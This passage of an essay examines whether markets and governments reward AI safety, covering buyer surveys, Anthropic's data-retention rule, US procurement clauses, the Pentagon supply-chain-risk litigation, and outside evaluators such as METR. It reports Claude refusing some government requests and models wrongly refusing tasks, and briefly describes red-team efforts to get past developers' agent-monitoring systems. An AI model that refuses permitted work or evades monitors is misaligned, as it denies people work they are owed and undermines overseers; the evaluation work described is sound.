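Tsoy finds that making someone pay for harm that nobody pays for now, as opposed to moving an existing loss, increases safety training if training can prevent most of the harm. If training can't prevent much of it, the extra cost can make the model less profitable to use and reduce investment in safety. A legal minimum for safety training would not reduce investment in the model, but too strict a minimum could lead firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market.

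### What buyers say they choose by

Surveys suggest that companies care about security, but usually less than about how well a model works. Investors in AI developers paid for some of the best-known surveys.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, asked companies in 2024 why they moved to a new model. In the results quoted on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2024), 46% mentioned security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. In mid-2025 Menlo surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and startups. *Changing of the guard*, from heise online, reports that 61% gave performance as a reason to switch providers, 36% price and only 22% security and compliance. The wording and the respondents may have differed, so the fall from 46% to 22% may not mean that companies stopped caring about security. They may also have ruled out insecure vendors before comparing the rest, in which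 case security would rarely be a reason to switch.

Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) found that only 11% of companies had switched vendors for any reason in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same vendor and 23% had changed nothing. A developer that made its models safer might therefore wait a long time to win customers from its rivals.

Wang and colleagues work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. They surveyed 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. At the time of the survey, 81% of the companies were using or testing three or more families of models, so moving work between developers may have become easier. Companies that preferred closed models, which only the developer can run or license, gave data security as one of their reasons. About 80% were comfortable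 using models hosted directly by a developer, up from about 40% in March 2024.

Each of the two investors ranked the company it had invested in first. Menlo found that Anthropic handled 32% of business use and OpenAI 25%. Wang and colleagues found that 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in their operations and 44% used Anthropic's. These figures are about half a year apart and measure different things, since a company can use both developers' models and do most of its work with one. But a survey's sponsor can choose which measure to emphasise, and these respondents were not a random sample of businesses.

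Two surveys from analyst firms found similar priorities among buyers. In Gartner's *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority*, a poll of 70 people that excluded cost, 36% chose performance and accuracy, 29% integration with other systems, and 23% privacy and security. In Futurum's survey, a larger share, 51%, chose data handling and privacy controls as a criterion, second only to a vendor's technical expertise and ahead of price at 45%.

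Anthropic's rapid growth to 11,900 large customers fits these answers. These businesses were willing to buy from a developer known for safety, but the number does not show that safety was why they bought. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, executives who used Anthropic's models for programming and data analysis pointed to rapid gains in ability. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers in the survey were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its most advanced models.

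Ability and reliability are hard to separate in these surveys, because code that works is both more useful and less likely to cause an accident. More than half of the executives told Wang and colleagues that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had sped up their use of AI, and they cited accuracy and greater trust among the reasons. This is good evidence for Amodei's claim that businesses value reliability.

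### Safeguards that mostly protect other people

Reliability and data security protect the buyer, while restraint on dangerous capabilities mostly protects other people. A bank gains almost nothing from a model that refuses to help design a biological weapon, because its staff would not ask for such help. The refusal benefits potential victims, who have no part in negotiating the fee. None of the leading answers in these surveys clearly concerns protecting them, though "security and safety" in Menlo's 2024 figures could include some of that protection.

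Such restraint can even hurt the buyer. A model that refuses to look for software flaws is less useful to criminals, but also to security researchers, who have to find a flaw in a company's software before they can fix it. Companies want this ability for defence. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the financial technology company FIS says it already tests Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems.

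Anthropic recovers some of the sales that refusals would otherwise cost by selling one model in two forms. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, but Mythos, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only to approved customers. A researcher without approval still has to use the restricted version. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it was responding to customers' feedback "on price, data retention, and safeguards", according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, but it is not clear how much of that feedback concerned refusals.

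### The data-retention rule on Claude Fable

The clearest case of a safeguard that put off customers is Anthropic's decision to store more of their data. Many businesses had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or the model's responses. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* ended this for its most capable models, including Fable, from June 9, 2026. Anthropic would keep prompts and responses for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. It already stored consumers' prompts and responses for safety purposes.

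The rule was meant to catch attackers who split their work into harmless-looking pieces. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. A system that checks each conversation and immediately deletes it would miss the connection. The rule also gave customers some protection, because attackers sometimes steal a company's login details and use its account. But much of the benefit would go to the companies the attackers planned to break into.

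Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) says that businesses in regulated industries understood the reason for Anthropic's data-storage rule but still couldn't use the models. Large companies usually review a vendor's security before they sign a contract, often with long questionnaires. To let Anthropic store sensitive data, these businesses would also have had to tell their own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage. Some had to follow strict rules on who could see legal advice, drug-safety reports or confidential financial information.

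In a risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI did not follow, and that same month it previewed a safety system that would work without retaining data. On September 1, Anthropic announced a replacement for the rule, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the 100 largest US companies and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

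Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes the first version, which Anthropic released in late November. Customers must still keep the records for 30 days, but can store them in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the records from time to time for signs of an attack. If it finds any, the customer receives an alert with the details and decides what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert, but can't see the records.

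This may work as well as the original rule for a bank whose login details have been stolen, because the bank has a strong reason to investigate. It may work less well when a customer's own employee is attacking somebody else, since the customer might prefer to keep that quiet. Anthropic had also justified the rule by saying that sophisticated attacks can spread across several accounts, and such an attack may be harder to piece together if the accounts belong to different companies that each hold their own records. Eligible customers could use Fable with no retention until the new system was ready, so they went nearly three months without the protection that Anthropic had called essential.

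Anthropic probably lost some sales over the dispute, but nobody outside the company can say how many. Zvi lists Fable's data-retention problem among the reasons Anthropic did worse than OpenAI in the third quarter. But some customers also disliked several of Anthropic's other models, and OpenAI had released a strong competitor. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic did not apply the retention rule to the latest version of its Opus model, so customers who objected could still buy from Anthropic.

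The outcome is partly encouraging because Anthropic, under pressure from customers, found a design that protects confidential data and still detects some misuse. Neither zero retention nor the original rule did both. But customers pushed hard for their own confidentiality, and the design kept misuse detection, which protects other people, because Anthropic insisted on it.

### Cheaper models that anyone can download

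A company that doesn't want a developer to retain its data can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. The developer then never sees the data, so it can't monitor for misuse.

In mid-2025, open-weight models handled 13% of business AI work, down from 19% six months earlier, and Menlo Ventures put them nine to twelve months behind the best closed models. Price has since made them more attractive. In a recent Capgemini study, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use open-weight models more over the next year as AI costs exceeded their budgets.

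In Tsoy's model, the option of using an open-weight model lowers the fee a provider can charge but does not change how much it spends on safety. Firms that switch lose the benefit of the provider's training. In the ten-firm example, a firm that switched would have to add 19,000 examples of its own instead of 15,000 to stay equally safe, which would cost an extra $40,000. It would switch if it saved more than that on fees, assuming the two models were otherwise equally good.

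That calculation includes only accidents that cost the firm money. A firm would have no similar reason to replace the provider's monitoring for biological weapons or attacks on other companies. If such safeguards make a closed model more expensive or awkward to use, some customers have a reason to choose a model without them.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

Some people who work on AI safety argue that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026 gave developers a much stronger commercial reason to invest in safety. On this view, developers spend on safety roughly what they expect to get back, and until the break-in they had underestimated how much an accident could cost them. Outside funding for the same kind of safety work would now add little, because developers would pay for it themselves.

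Hugging Face was not an OpenAI customer, but customers might still care about dangers to outsiders because these can put them at risk too. For example, if a bank gives an AI agent access to its network and the agent breaks into someone else's, the bank might be sued. In the ten-firm example, if all the firms doubled their estimates of what accidents would cost them, each would want about 28,300 examples of safety data instead of 20,000.

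There are some signs that business customers are starting to favor safer models. While designing its new safeguards, Anthropic found that businesses wanted help monitoring both AI agents and their own staff. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI held back a new model in late September after poor results in safety tests. OpenAI may have been worried about customers, but it also had to consider regulators and the public.

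Sales give less support to the idea that business customers pay for safer models. The break-in became public early in the third quarter, yet by Zvi's account OpenAI did better than Anthropic that quarter. Reuters cited figures from Ramp in September showing that OpenAI's newest model received about 13% of the business AI spending Ramp tracks, and Claude Fable about 8%. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins of its own by then, so customers could not avoid the problem by switching between the two companies. Customers may well have grown more worried about AI agents, but they did not obviously punish OpenAI for what its agents had done.

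## When government contracts reward caution and when they punish it

Business customers have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers. A government is supposed to act for the public, so it could pay for those safeguards, and developers would have to provide them or give up government contracts.

Suppose a government wants developers to let outside experts test their models. It could refuse to consider bids from developers that don't, or give tested models extra points when it scores the bids. It could write the tests into the contract and withhold payment from a developer that skips them. It could also threaten to exclude that developer from future contracts.

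A minimum safety requirement gives a developer no reason to exceed it. Scoring bids on safety can reward every improvement, but whether a safer bid wins depends on how many points safety is worth. Suppose an agency gives up to 80 points for price and performance and up to 20 for safety. A careful developer that scores 70 and 18 beats a more capable one that scores 76 and 8, by 88 points to 84. If safety counted for only 10 points and price and performance for 90, the same bids would score 87.75 and 89.5, and the more capable developer would win.

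### What US agencies ask for

Developers that want to handle sensitive federal data need a security authorisation. The main one comes from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the security of cloud services. The process is often slow, so developers have sold their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms while they waited, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. FedRAMP rewards developers for protecting the government's data, but it doesn't test whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

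The White House budget office sets broader rules for buying AI. On April 3, 2025, it issued memoranda M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it, which replaced the previous administration's rules, according to the Department of Energy (2026). M-25-21 comes closest to requiring less risk to the public, because agencies must test an AI system before relying on it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety.

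A later memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is mainly about accuracy and political bias. Issued on December 11, it directs agencies to write two principles into new contracts for large language models. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The rules don't bind national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply them there.

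Agencies must also ask vendors for their acceptable use policies and for documents that typically describe a model's training, known risks and test results. Vought allows agencies to use this information when they compare bids, so an agency could give a developer credit for careful testing. But the memorandum requires them to check only for accuracy and neutrality. Agencies must make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation.

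The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for the rest of the government, rewrote its AI clause twice in 2026. The draft of March 6 would have let the government use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. It also said that a system "must not refuse" requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The draft would therefore have overridden limits on use that another part of the government was asking vendors to disclose.

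After criticism from industry, the GSA withdrew the broad licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause took effect on October 19. It covers GSA contracts in which a language model is an important part of the product and handles government data. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that vendors must give agencies reasonable means of human oversight and report security incidents within 72 hours. They must also disclose whether they changed a model to satisfy a foreign government. The government can test a model for safety and bias and suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

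Human oversight and incident reports can reduce risk to everyone, but most of the clause protects the government from data leaks, foreign influence and loss of access to its own information.

The European Union's model clauses for public buyers focus more on the people an AI system affects. A version published in March 2025 follows the EU's AI Act and includes terms on risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy. It has a full set of clauses for systems that the act classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, and a lighter set for others. But the clauses are voluntary, and the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

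### How the Pentagon dispute began

The military had already accepted limits on how it could use Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began using a special version called Claude Gov in March 2025. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a human decision.

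These limits did not stop Anthropic from winning government work. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first AI system on the military's classified network, according to Gold in *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business impact than feared*.

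In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms in all its contracts for AI services.

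Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

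The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days. That week OpenAI made a deal to supply models for classified systems. OpenAI said the deal respected the two limits Anthropic wanted, but in a leaked memo Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone.

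The formal designation, which Anthropic received on March 4, was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. As Gold reports, Amodei said the designation banned contractors only from using Claude directly in their Pentagon contracts. Microsoft's lawyers agreed, so the company kept offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon.

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. On March 4 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic two days earlier, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the company and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model around the same time.

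### The case for control and the case for limits

The Pentagon argues that it can't rely on a tool if the vendor can decide how the military uses it. A senior official told CNN that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Michael said Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

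Thayer (2026) makes a more general version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer thinks a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses makes operations less certain. This concern is serious because a commander who discovers a restriction during an operation may have no time to find another tool.

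Anthropic argues that it knows better than its customer where its models fail. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows uses that existing law did not anticipate, such as combining records the government can already obtain lawfully into a detailed picture of somebody's life. Amodei said the limits concerned broad areas of use and did not give Anthropic a say in particular operations. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

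The government first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic gave the California court unrebutted evidence that it could not change a deployed model, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts. The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

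A stronger version of the concern is that Anthropic could train the next model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model, but tests can miss rare refusals. A model that refused one task in 10,000 would have about a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 randomly chosen test tasks without refusing any. The same problem could arise with any developer's model, though, and the government conceded in court that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI systems whose workings are hard to inspect. It based its case on a lack of trust in Anthropic.

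### Two laws and two court rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court on March 9. The laws look similar, but a few words made a large difference:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
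| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling in 2026 | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld on September 25, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already blocked the designation under Section 3252 and the broader orders on March 26. In August she ruled that Anthropic was not an adversary trying to sabotage the military, and that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising the government's views on AI. The government's threat to use the Defense Production Act weakened its case, because the threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, but not that it could impose such broad penalties.

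In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under Section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform some tasks and that Claude had refused government requests more than once. One refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority still concluded that such training could count as manipulation.

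The judges said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), so they did not have to find that the company meant any harm. They accepted that it had "noble intentions". They also disagreed with Lin about the government's motive, finding that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

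Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, because the words around it do. Under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that this reading could also apply to ordinary features of commercial software, such as a vendor's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

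On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

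### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February. The designation put far more revenue at risk because it affected other customers. Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures stayed in place, it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It estimated that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

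The government's actions quickly did some damage to Anthropic's business. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, even though that is a civilian agency.

Anthropic's annualised revenue nevertheless rose almost sixfold between February and the end of October, so even a loss of several billion dollars would have been small compared with the increase. When Anthropic complained of damage to its reputation, the appeals court's majority pointed out that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

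This growth does not show that Anthropic exaggerated the threat, because its estimate assumed that all the measures would take full effect, and Lin blocked the widest of them within a month. Anthropic's customers also wanted Claude for programming and other work that had little to do with the government. A developer that earned half its revenue from defence contractors might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms.

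The same figures suggest that a government can't buy much caution with a single contract. If a new safeguard cost a developer $200 million a year, the developer would not adopt it to win a contract worth $100 million a year. The government would have more influence if it coordinated its agencies or required its contractors' suppliers to adopt the same safeguard.

Former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and civil liberties groups backed Anthropic in court, as did some employees of OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman told the Pentagon that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk. But this support is not a measure of public opinion, and supporters had different reasons. Technology trade groups, for example, worried that the government might treat their own members the same way. None of this shows that Anthropic won enough new customers to make up for the ones it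 lost.

### Whether limits on use make a developer safer

The two limits in Anthropic's Pentagon contract could reduce harm only if the Pentagon obeyed them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they existed only on paper, and Anthropic could not technically enforce them or directly see what the military did with Claude. The limits did not make Claude less likely to malfunction, as testing or training can.

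Even then, the Pentagon might do the same thing with another developer's model. Suppose an autonomous weapon running on Claude would make 10 serious errors a year, and one running on a competitor's model would make 12. If Anthropic refuses and there is a 90% chance that the Pentagon uses the competitor's model instead, Anthropic reduces the harm its own model could cause, but the expected total rises to 10.8 errors a year. In this example, refusing reduces expected errors only if the chance of replacement is below about 83%.

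Replacing Anthropic is less of a problem if competitors insist on the same limits, as OpenAI says it did. If the Pentagon follows those limits, the public may be just as well protected, even though Anthropic lost the work. But if OpenAI's limits are weaker than it says, the work has gone to a vendor that offers less protection.

Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons partly because its models are not reliable enough, so it might have less reason to refuse if they improved. Better models would not remove its objection to mass surveillance, because a more reliable system would be better at watching people and could do more harm. A lawful use can still be harmful if the law does not yet account for what AI can do.

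Refusing these uses can therefore lower a developer's risk profile, which covers its conduct as well as its models, but it is not good evidence that the model is safer in other ways. For example, Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, and a developer that accepted every lawful use might still have tested its model more carefully than one that refused some.

### Buying protection from the wrong risks

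Government buyers reward developers for reducing the risks that the buyers fear. Suppose an agency is choosing between two models for thousands of sensitive tasks. One is more cautious but sometimes refuses a task it should perform. The other nearly always does what the agency asks but harms outsiders more often. Each wrong refusal costs the agency $10 million. Each case of harm costs outsiders $10 million but costs the agency only $1 million, through complaints and bad publicity.

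| For every 1,000 tasks | Cautious model | Compliant model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cases of harm to outsiders | 1 | 3 |
| Cost felt by the agency | $11 million | $4 million |
| Cost to the agency and outsiders | $20 million | $31 million |

The agency would choose the compliant model, although the cautious one is better for society. It would choose the cautious model only if it felt more than 45% of the harm to outsiders.

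Elections can push a government toward caution when voters can see the harm. If an AI system wrongly cancelled thousands of people's benefits, they would complain to their representatives. Secret surveillance is harder to notice, and many victims of a faulty weapon would live in other countries. Voters also want a military that works, so the Pentagon's fear of a refusal is a public concern too. The appeals court majority said the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance these risks. Anthropic was in effect asking for a different balance from the one its customer had chosen.

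The two kinds of risk sometimes overlap. In its contracts with AI companies, the Pentagon has asked them to forecast the dangers of their future models so that the military can avoid "strategic surprise", according to an AI Now Institute summary of reporting by The Intercept. These forecasts could also help protect the public. But Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, would prefer independent assessments because, she says, the companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products.

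Even a government that wants to reward caution may not do so for long. The budget office replaced the previous administration's AI rules within three months of Trump taking office. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and the GSA can withdraw its clause, which is not yet a formal regulation. Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement in July 2025 with its two limits in place, then lost the Pentagon's business seven months later because of them. This uncertainty gives developers the same reason to put off costly safeguards as investors' changing tastes do.

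## How outsiders can tell which developer is safer

Investors, business customers and governments can reward a safer developer only if they know which one it is. Even the developers find this hard. Sam Altman has said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully understands the other's safety practices, although both employ experts who test AI models. Most fund managers and purchasing departments know far less.

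### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can ruin a market. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they withdraw, the average gets worse and buyers offer even less.

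Suppose half of all AI developers are careful and half are careless, and customers pay what they think a model is worth to them. The careless developers' models are worth less because they cause more accidents. Customers who can't tell the two kinds of developer apart will pay $8.5 million a year for a model from either.

| Per customer, per year | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
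| Value to the customer | $10 million | $7 million |
| Cost to supply | $9 million | $6.5 million |
| Profit if customers can tell them apart | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Profit if they can't | −$0.5 million | $2 million |

The careful developer has to leave the market or cut its safety work. Once customers realise that only careless developers remain, the price falls to $7 million. The extra safety cost $2.5 million and was worth $3 million to the customer, so both developer and customer could have gained from it. If more than two-thirds of developers were careful, the average price would cover a careful developer's costs, but each could still save $2.5 million by becoming careless without losing revenue.

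Customers can judge some kinds of quality by using a model. A company soon notices if a model writes code that doesn't work, but it learns nothing from a year of ordinary use about whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon. The lemons problem is therefore worst for rare and severe harms.

### When a signal works

A careful seller can show that it is careful by doing something a careless one would find too expensive to copy. Michael Spence worked out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can learn something from a degree if able students find it easier to earn one.

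Let $B$ be the extra amount customers pay for a model they believe is careful, and $S$ the extra cost of being careful. A signal separates the two developers if

$$c_{\text{careful}} < B - S \quad \text{and} \quad c_{\text{careless}} > B$$

where $c$ is what the signal costs each of them. In the example, $B$ is $3 million and $S$ is $2.5 million. The signal must cost the careful developer less than $0.5 million per customer and the careless one more than $3 million.

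An indemnity can be a signal that a developer is safer, and Tomei and colleagues note that some AI vendors have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. But these promises protect customers, so outsiders can learn little from them about the danger to anyone else.

### What developers publish about themselves

A safety framework costs a careless developer no more to write than a careful one. The expense comes from following it, and developers can rewrite it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level of safeguards without the detailed definition it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a 2024 revision. Anthropic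 had disclosed the change in a linked document but not in the main list of revisions, where a customer would be more likely to see it.

Anthropic's risk reports contain more evidence. Anthropic's own staff write them, with better access than any outsider, and the company pays for them and decides what to publish. US agencies must already ask vendors for documents of this kind. Zvi thinks better of Anthropic for its August 2026 report because the company disclosed alarming things when it didn't have to. A company that only wanted to look good would probably have left them out, but Zvi also assumes that Anthropic didn't leave out something worse.

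Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, could compare that report with a private version. The main issue was a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company reaches when AI lets it make two years' progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

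Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version of this claim. The company's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

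METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

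Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could not tell from it that the company thought it might have crossed the threshold. The true figure is very uncertain. METR's best estimate for October was about 2, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The philosopher Toby Ord gets about 1.4 from the published test scores after allowing for one unusually large training run. If Ord is right, Anthropic was probably below the threshold in August. Days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

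### What outside evaluators can see

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before. In its first review of the company, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance, but acknowledged that a determined developer could game its methods. In March, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly. In May, METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, and said it expected the company to update the public version.

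Donors pay for this work. METR accepts no fees from developers, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can operate without developers' money, but it still needs their permission to look inside their companies.

For its November assessment, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including staff surveys, figures on training, and test scores for unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. In return, according to Zvi, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed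 most of the evidence METR found most informative. Investors could read METR's conclusions but could not check most of the reasoning behind them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The evidence that would convince an investor can indeed help a competitor build more powerful models. But a developer could also cite commercial sensitivity to hide bad news, and outsiders can't tell whether it is doing so.

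In mid-October, three weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic began a separate arrangement with narrower limits. It gave six METR employees computers, office space and access similar to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can demand redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions.

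Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic says evaluators of frontier models must meet: expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's arrangement does not meet the last condition, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

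Comparing two developers is harder still. The closest thing to a matched test is METR's attempts to get past the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's system and found "several novel vulnerabilities". In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's system and found "a number of novel vulnerabilities". Readers can't tell from those descriptions which company is safer, and both systems may have changed since.

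No public evidence shows that an investor or lender has offered better terms because of a METR review. Anthropic sold its shares above the original price range 13 days after the November assessment. Investors may have ignored METR's warning or expected faster research to bring faster growth.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to make comparison easier by grading developers like students. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven volunteer experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3. Three of the six areas appear here beside it:

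| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
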